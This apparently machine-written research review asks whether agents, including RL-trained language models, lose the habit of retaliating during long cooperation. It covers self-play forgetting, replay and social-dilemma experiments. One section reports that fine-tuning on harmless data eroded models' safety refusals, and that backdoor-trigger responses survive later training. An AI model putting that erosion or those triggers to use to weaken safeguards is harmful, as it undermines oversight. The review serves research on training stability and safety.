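In some experiments, agents punish by giving up some of their own reward to reduce another agent's, instead of defecting in the next round. This makes punishments easy to count, but a falling count could mean either that agents have become less likely to retaliate or that there are fewer defections to punish.

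In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) trained populations of five agents for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each. After each game, an agent could punish its partner, in which case the punisher lost 10 points and the partner lost 3. An agent that punished a defector also received a bonus. When the bonus was 7 points, the punisher still had a net loss of 3, and no population learned to punish or to cooperate. Cooperation emerged when the bonus was 12, which gave the punisher a net gain of 2.

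In the successful populations, agents began to single out defectors around episode 140. Cooperation rose quickly from about episode 350, and by episode 475 punishment had become rare. Punishment would be expected to fall even if the agents were as ready to punish as before, because there were fewer defections to punish. For example, if agents punish 90% of defections, and defections fall from 60% of moves to 10%, punishments fall from 54% of opportunities to 9%.

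Dasgupta and Musolesi report the share of punishments that fall on defectors. That share can stay at 100% while agents leave more and more defections unpunished. The useful measure would be the share of defections that agents punish.

Without partner choice, defection and punishment rose and fell in small cycles after episode 750. The agents evidently still punished when defection returned. But the cycles may have begun because punishment had weakened, and averages over 20 runs and 100 episodes are too coarse to show whether punishment or defection changed first. The agents also kept practising punishment, because at least 20% of the time they chose at random whether to punish.

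This would be a good setting for testing forgetting because punishing a defector always brings a net gain in reward. An agent has no reward-based reason to stop, so if it punished a smaller share of defections over time, interference would be the likely cause.

Populations in which bystanders punished others became cooperative sooner, but their agents never stopped punishing some cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that defection became rare before all the agents had seen enough examples to learn whom to punish. If so, cooperation that develops quickly can prevent agents from learning to punish accurately and also deprive them of practice later.

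*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) shows that punishment can become rare while agents remain just as ready to punish. In one version of the method, the agents' probability of punishing a defection was fixed at 1. When these agents trained together, they learned to avoid being punished, so punishments became infrequent. The same agents kept punishing a partner that was programmed to always defect.

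These agents could not have forgotten how to punish, because Tang and colleagues had programmed the rule for when to do so. A separate network identified defections, and they froze it before training the agents' ordinary behaviour, so cooperative training could not interfere with the rule or the network. Developers could protect retaliation in the same way, although a frozen network might misjudge new forms of defection.

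In the full method, the probability of punishing equals the fraction of past time windows in which punishment was not judged ineffective. Punishment is never judged ineffective in windows with hardly any defections. If punishment failed in the first ten windows and ninety peaceful ones followed, the probability would rise from near zero to about 90%. Long periods of cooperation therefore make these agents more likely to punish, which is the opposite of what interference did in the worked example.

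### Practice from arbitrary rules

Another way to keep agents in practice is to give them more rules to enforce. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, studied agents that gathered berries, some poisonous. The poison took effect only after a delay, so agents had trouble learning which berries to avoid. A taboo on the poisonous berries helped them learn, because other agents punished violations immediately.

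The researchers then added a taboo on a harmless berry. Agents learned faster and more stably to punish violations and obey the taboos, and they did better in the middle stages of learning. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, a 2022 paper from the same line of research, likewise concludes that apparently pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and follow rules in general.

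A pointless rule might also preserve enforcement once agents obey the important one. A population that no longer eats poisonous berries could stay in practice by punishing agents that eat harmless ones. But agents learn to obey the pointless rule too, so violations of it become rare. To keep agents in practice, a designer would need a rule that they keep breaking or a new rule from time to time.

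Enforcing a taboo also differs from retaliation. The punishers in the 2022 experiment were third parties, not victims. Dasgupta and Musolesi point out that berries were plentiful, so agents faced no conflict between their own interests and the group's. A direct test would let agents learn both rules, remove all violations for a long time, and then force one violation of each.

### Forgotten answers in competitive games

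Developers of game-playing agents have long known that an agent can forget how to counter a strategy its opponents no longer use. In self-play, once an agent reliably beats an early attack, its copies stop attacking early, and later training can weaken the defence. The early attack then works again, and the cycle can repeat.

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, trained in a league of current and past agents so that it wouldn't forget how to beat earlier opponents. Its main agents played about a third of their games against their current selves and half against past players, favouring those they found hard to beat. Up to 15% of their games were against opponents that had exposed their weaknesses and former versions of the main agents that they could no longer beat.

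The developers measured forgetting by an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions. Agents trained by self-play alone had high ratings but forgot more than those that also played past versions. An agent can therefore have a high average rating even after it has lost a response, much as agents can cooperate at a high rate after losing the habit of retaliating.

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in the same year, played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against past versions. It, too, played more often against the past versions it still had trouble beating.

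More recent work on the board game Go shows that self-play can leave gaps even in very strong players. In research published in 2023, programs trained to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program, won more than 97% of their games against it with unusual play that ordinary opponents handle easily. KataGo had probably never learned the right response, since self-play had given it little reason to explore such positions.

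Unlike these skills, retaliating only after a defection doesn't reduce an agent's reward while its partner cooperates. In StarCraft, a player often has to build defences before knowing whether an attack is coming. If nobody attacks early, those defences waste resources, so agents get more reward if they stop building them. Some of what looks like forgetting in competitive games may therefore be a sensible response to current opponents, but that explanation doesn't apply to retaliation among agents that always cooperate.

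In a competitive game such as StarCraft, one player's loss is also the other's gain, so opponents constantly search for forgotten defences, and training is likely to reveal them. A cooperative partner may have learned that defection brings no benefit and stopped trying it, so training may not reveal that an agent no longer retaliates.

Playing against past versions of itself would help an agent preserve retaliation only if some of those versions defect. Suppose an experimenter saves copies at regular intervals and only the first 5% come from before cooperation stabilized. If the agent plays 20% of its games against randomly chosen past versions, it will meet an early copy in 1% of its games. Favouring difficult opponents would raise that figure. For example, if opponents were chosen in proportion to the square of the agent's failure rate against them, one it beats half the time would appear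 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time.

The prisoner's dilemma has no wins, so a training program would need another way to measure how difficult an opponent is. The agent's own reward would be a poor measure, because even a perfect retaliator earns about 1 point per round against a persistent defector and 3 against a cooperator, so the program would keep choosing defectors however well the agent handled them. A better measure would be how much more the agent could have earned against that opponent. This gap is close to zero for an agent that already retaliates, and it grows if the agent starts to forget how.

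## Language models: what continued training does to unused behaviour

Most language models are trained in several stages. Pretraining on large amounts of text gives a model general abilities, supervised fine-tuning trains it to reproduce example answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers it generates itself. Human writing contains many examples of retaliation, so a model may know how to retaliate before it plays its first game. Later training could gradually erase this behaviour if the model never has reason to use it.

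### Forgetting on a fixed set of tasks

Most of the single-agent experiments moved an agent from one task to another. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, found that a language model can forget even if the set of tasks never changes. As the model improves, its answers change, and so do the problems it can learn from. Shen and colleagues call this endogenous forgetting because the model's own changes cause the shift in its training data. Cooperating agents go through the same kind of shift when defection disappears from a game whose rules stay the same.

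The researchers ran reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and saved the successful answers that this training reinforced. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train two copies of the original model on these answers. One copy received them in the order the first run had produced them, and the other in random order. Both copies trained on every answer once, with the same settings, so any difference between them must come from the order.

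Let m(q, t) be the probability that the model solves problem q at checkpoint t, and let m*(q, t) be the highest probability it has reached at any checkpoint so far. Shen and colleagues average two quantities over a set of test problems:

attained gain = m*(q, t) − m(q, 0)

unrecovered loss = m*(q, t) − m(q, t)

The overall improvement is the gain minus the loss, so the average can rise despite a lot of forgetting. The table gives the results for one model, Llama 3.2 3B, on coding problems.

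| | Original order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate before training | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| Attained gain (points) | 41.8 | 37.5 |
| Unrecovered loss (points) | 12.4 | 4.3 |
| Final success rate | 53.2% | 57.0% |
| Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts | 71.2% | 77.6% |

Random order reduced the unrecovered loss in all six combinations of model and task, and raised the final success rate in four. This is good evidence that the order of the data can cause forgetting by itself. An agent whose partner has stopped defecting is like the first copy, because all its rounds after a defection came early and later data can overwrite what it learned from them.

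Repetition seems to protect some of what a model learns. The training set had only 320 coding problems, so each came up often, and reinforcement learning caused little forgetting on them. It caused unrecovered losses of 6 to 9 points on coding problems outside the set. On maths, however, the models also forgot problems from their training set. A post-defection state that no longer occurs is more like the coding problems outside the training set.

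### Replay during reinforcement learning

During real training, a model can replay its old answers but cannot mix in ones it has yet to produce. Shen and colleagues had the model store its correct answers and, alongside each normal update, raise the probability of a sample of them. They sampled more often from problems that the model had rarely solved when it last tried them.

Replay reduced the unrecovered loss in seven of eight settings. The largest reduction was on maths for a model with 8 billion parameters, where the loss fell from 17.5 points to 4.5. This model's attained gain also shrank, from 28.2 points to 22.1, but its final success rate rose from 34.4% to 41.3%.

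The exception was a set of puzzles in which letters stand for the digits of a sum. Without replay, the unrecovered loss was only 0.2 points, because the model had learned little that it could lose. It largely stopped improving within 150 steps. It had forgotten how to solve some of the training puzzles, so it no longer produced correct answers to them that training could reinforce. It ended up solving 31.8% of the test puzzles, and giving it 64 attempts at each one did not help. With replay, it solved 58.6%. Relearning retaliation could stall in the same way once a model has almost stopped trying it.

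A penalty for departing from the original model was less reliable than replay at preventing forgetting. On maths, it held back learning and still allowed more forgetting. It can only protect what the original model could already do, so it might preserve retaliation learned in pretraining but not retaliation learned in games.

Replay also suits puzzles better than retaliation, because a correct solution doesn't go out of date when a partner changes.

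### When every answer earns the same reward

These experiments used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models. The learner generates a group of G answers to the same problem and compares the reward of each with the group's average:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_G)/G

A positive advantage Aᵢ makes answer i more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the reward produces no gradient.

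The same happens with groups of cooperative games. Eight ten-round games between two players contain 160 moves. If each move has a 1% chance of being a defection, 20% of such groups contain no defections, and if the chance is 0.1%, 85% contain none. In groups without defections, every player earns the same, so the reward leaves the model unchanged.

A group that produces a gradient contains a defection and, unless the defection came in the last round, the partner's response to it. When a model trains only on such games, the updates that train cooperation therefore usually also train its response to defection, which should slow forgetting.

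But comparing whole games is a noisy way to learn that response. Suppose a Pavlov partner defects by accident early in one game while the other games in the group stay cooperative. Punishing the partner at once earns 1 in the next round and 3 in each round after that, which is 2 points less in total than the other games earn. Waiting a round before punishing earns 0, then 1, then 3 in each later round, which is 5 points less. Punishing at once is the better response, but the update still discourages it because that game did worse than the rest of the group.

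If the model punishes immediately 90% of the time, each accident has a 90% chance of slightly weakening retaliation and a 10% chance of strengthening it a lot. On average the updates strengthen retaliation, but with only five accidents there is a 59% chance that every one weakens it.

Even when the reward signal is zero, an entropy bonus or weight decay still alters the parameters. PPO, which estimates advantages with a learned value function, can produce updates even if all the rewards are equal. Most importantly, developers usually train a language model on many kinds of task together. Updates from maths and coding problems would keep changing the shared parameters, while the cooperative games contributed nothing to counteract them.

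Shen and colleagues tested whether the missing gradient explains the forgetting. They repeated the supervised experiment with the answers from all-correct groups included, so that the model kept training on problems it had mastered. The results hardly changed. For Llama 3.2 3B on coding, the unrecovered loss was 12.5 points in the original order and 4.1 in random order.

### Why reinforcement learning can still forget less than supervised training

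In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared models that had learned a new task about equally well, and found that those trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier knowledge than those trained by supervised fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports the same pattern across several tasks and models, comparing the reinforcement learning method GRPO with supervised training on answers written by a larger model.

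Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far training moves the model. They measure this with KL divergence, which is zero if two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ. The further a model had moved from its original behaviour on the new task, the more it had forgotten elsewhere. Reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original model because it learns from answers the model already gives, whereas supervised training can pull the model towards answers it would never have written.

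A model's own answers also make good replay data. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on a sequence of tasks and measured backward transfer, the effect of later training on earlier tasks. One model with 7 billion parameters scored −13.93. Its score improved to −2.29 when its own earlier answers made up 1% of the training data, and to −0.65 when they made up 10%.

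These results are consistent with endogenous forgetting, because reinforcement learning can cause less forgetting than supervised training and still cause a good deal over a long run. Shenfeld and colleagues compare the two training methods by their effect on abilities outside the new task, whereas Shen and colleagues follow a single method over time and measure its effect on problems of the same kind.

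A small change in behaviour on the training task also does not guarantee that the agent will keep retaliating. In the logistic example, the agent's rate of cooperation after cooperation rises from 88% to 98%, while its rate of retaliation after defection falls from 88% to 50%. The KL divergence between the old and new policies is about 0.07 after cooperation and 0.43 after defection, six times as large. When the bias falls further, from −4 to −6, the divergence for that step is thirty times as large after defection as after cooperation. Measuring divergence only on cooperative rounds would therefore suggest that the agent had barely changed.

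### Refusals and other responses that training never triggers

Refusal is the best-known example of an unused response that language models can lose. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on harmless instructions made GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 more likely to comply with harmful requests. The data contained no examples of such compliance, so this looks like forgetting rather than unlearning. Training on helpful answers carried over to requests that called for a refusal, much as training on cooperation could carry over to the rounds after a defection.

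The same group reported in 2024 that safety training had mainly affected the first few words of a model's answers, and that limiting changes to those words during fine-tuning preserved more of the refusals. In a simple game the whole response may be a single word, so further training could remove retaliation just as easily as refusals. These experiments used supervised training, however, and reinforcement learning might do less damage.

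On the other hand, researchers have trained models to respond in a particular way to a rare trigger, and found that the response can survive a lot of later training that never includes the trigger. The difference may be partly due to how distinctive the input is. A trigger is often an odd phrase that appears nowhere else, while a harmful request can read much like a harmless one. A game history with one defection may differ from a cooperative history by a single word, which would make retaliation more like refusal than like a triggered response in this respect.

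In *Pedagogical Games*, language models trained only on numerical games, with explicit moral rewards, took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated settings. The reduction occurred only with repeated public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. Training on a game can therefore improve behaviour well outside it, but the effect depends on the game in ways that are hard to predict.

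### Models trained in social dilemmas

Ordinary reinforcement learning usually removes cooperation from language models before its effect on retaliation can be studied. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open models with GRPO against copies of themselves. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every model started out partly cooperative and moved towards constant defection. The models learned not to cooperate because the reward in those games favoured defection, so this is not a case of forgetting an unused behaviour.

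Piche and colleagues then used a method called Advantage Alignment, which changes how much credit the learner gives each move. In place of the agent's own advantage A¹ₜ, a move in round t gets

A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ, summed over earlier rounds k < t

where A²ₜ is the partner's advantage and β sets the strength of the extra term. The sum measures how well the agent has been doing recently. If its partner has just defected, the sum is negative, and a move that hurts the partner (a negative A²ₜ) then earns extra credit. If the agent has been doing well, a move that helps the partner earns extra credit. The method therefore rewards retaliation directly, even against a partner that the agent would do better to forgive.

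With this change, Qwen 2.5 7B learned to play much like Tit-for-Tat. Piche and colleagues tested the finished agents with four kinds of partner.

- *Copies of themselves.* The agents cooperated almost all the time, earning 2.96 points per round out of a possible 3.
- *Always-Cooperate.* They cooperated with it in the prisoner's dilemma. In a game about dividing items they partly exploited it, earning 134 points to its 103.
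- *Always-Defect.* In the prisoner's dilemma they cooperated in the first round, lost it, and then defected.
- *New learners.* A model trained against a frozen agent learned to cooperate with it. By contrast, a model trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model without this training, learned to exploit it after about 50 steps.

This is the clearest demonstration of trained retaliation in a language model, and it shows that retaliation can deter a learning partner. It doesn't show whether retaliation lasts under stable cooperation, because all the tests came at the end of training. The agents were also unlikely to run short of practice at retaliating, because half of their training games could be against past versions of themselves and an entropy bonus kept their moves in the prisoner's dilemma somewhat random.

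The extra term protects mainly against unlearning. It is the product of two advantages, so if stable play makes each ten times smaller, the term becomes a hundred times smaller. It has little effect until someone defects, so it would do little to stop other training from changing the response in the meantime.

Piche and colleagues ran a version without past opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, those agents still earned 2.84 points per round, so they reached stable cooperation without a supply of old partners. The published comparison gives only their rewards. Continuing to train them against their current selves, and testing them against Always-Defect every few hundred steps, would directly test whether they lose the habit of retaliating. The test should also record malformed answers, which could be mistaken for a loss of retaliation. One of the eight prisoner's dilemma runs with the full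 method was unstable, and in the failed runs the models often stopped following the required format.

A partner's defections don't always teach a model to retaliate. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of small Gemma models with PPO. Two ordinary learners ended up always defecting and earned 1 point each per round. The researchers then replaced one with a "shaper", which updated its parameters only after its partner had updated several times, so it could learn to influence how the partner changed. The shaper cooperated at first, then gradually stopped. By the end it earned 3.96 points per round while its partner earned 0.10, less than the partner would have earned by always defecting.

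That partner kept cooperating while the shaper defected in nearly every round. A likely reason is that the partner had almost stopped trying to defect, so it seldom discovered that defecting would earn it more. Lack of experience with defection cannot be the reason, because the shaper defected so often. The researchers did not test earlier copies of the partner, so it is unclear whether it ever retaliated. If an agent has lost the habit during a long period of cooperation, facing a persistent defector might not restore it.

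Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome. Every run then reached stable cooperation, and the ordinary learner earned 2.86 points per round. They did not force a defection in these runs, but doing so would be easy. The ordinary learner sees only the last pair of moves and answers with a single word, so an experimenter could read its probability of retaliating from the model at each checkpoint.

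| Training | Outcome | Evidence about retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Piche and colleagues, GRPO | Constant defection | None, since the agents defect anyway |
| Piche and colleagues, Advantage Alignment | Cooperation | Retaliates at the end of training |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues, exploitative shaper | Partner cooperates while exploited | Partner does not retaliate at the end of training |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues, cooperative shaper | Cooperation | No forced defection |

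The choice of training partner could decide the result of such tests. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained a Gemma model in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, against either Tit-for-Tat or another learning model. A scripted Tit-for-Tat partner would be a poor choice for studying forgetting, because it teaches a patient agent to forgive. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents against a varied mix of partners. The agents learned to adapt to each partner during play and to cooperate. Such a mix could keep agents practising retaliation throughout training, provided some partners defect.

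### Retaliation that comes from the prompt

A language model can also retaliate without any training in games, because of its instructions or what it reads about earlier rounds. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) prompted agents to punish a partner who exploited them. The researchers inferred from the agents' written reasoning and moves that the weight an agent put on other players' payoffs dropped to nearly zero as soon as one of those players stopped cooperating.

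Without such instructions, results vary widely between models. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its behaviour substantially when its partner always defected, while DeepSeek-R1 defected in the prisoner's dilemma whatever its partner did. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that models cooperated more with generous partners than with extortionate ones. But in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), where players could pay to punish one another, being punished in one round was almost uncorrelated with punishing others in the next. Models of intermediate size tended to punish the players who had contributed most.

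*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) classes a model as a strict reciprocator if it cooperates more than 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and less than 10% of the time after its partner defects. This measure would also suit trained agents, but the second rate is unreliable for very cooperative pairs because it is calculated from few defections.

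The models' parameters stay fixed in all these experiments, so the results don't show how training changes retaliation. Prompts could still help diagnose a loss of retaliation. If a trained model no longer retaliates by itself but does so when told to play Tit-for-Tat, it has lost the habit but not the ability. This check works best in simple games. When Piche and colleagues told an untrained model to play Tit-for-Tat, it did so in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate robustly in their two more complicated games.

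*Coopshift* (Liu, Du et al., 2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of training because it compares versions of the same model from different training stages. It covers seven families of open models, each with a pretrained version, a version after supervised fine-tuning, and a version after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds and could see either the last two rounds or the last forty. Seeing forty rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the pretrained models, 8 after supervised fine-tuning, and 11 after the final stage.

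This may be because the later versions react more strongly to past defections, so two of them playing each other provoke more defection. If so, general assistant training does not make models more forgiving. But the later versions also cooperated less overall, and none of this training took place in a game where cooperation had become stable.

Liu and colleagues also showed the models scripted game histories and asked for their next move. In one history, everyone cooperates for 20 rounds, then the partners defect for 20 rounds while the model's own player keeps cooperating. This is close to a forced-deviation test at three stages of training, but the published results average it with the other histories. Only the version that shows all 40 rounds would be informative, because the shorter versions leave out the cooperative period and look the same as a history in which the partners always defected.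 Comparing the model's answers to the full history and to one where the partners defect for all 40 rounds would show whether a record of cooperation makes it slower to retaliate, and whether that changes between training stages.
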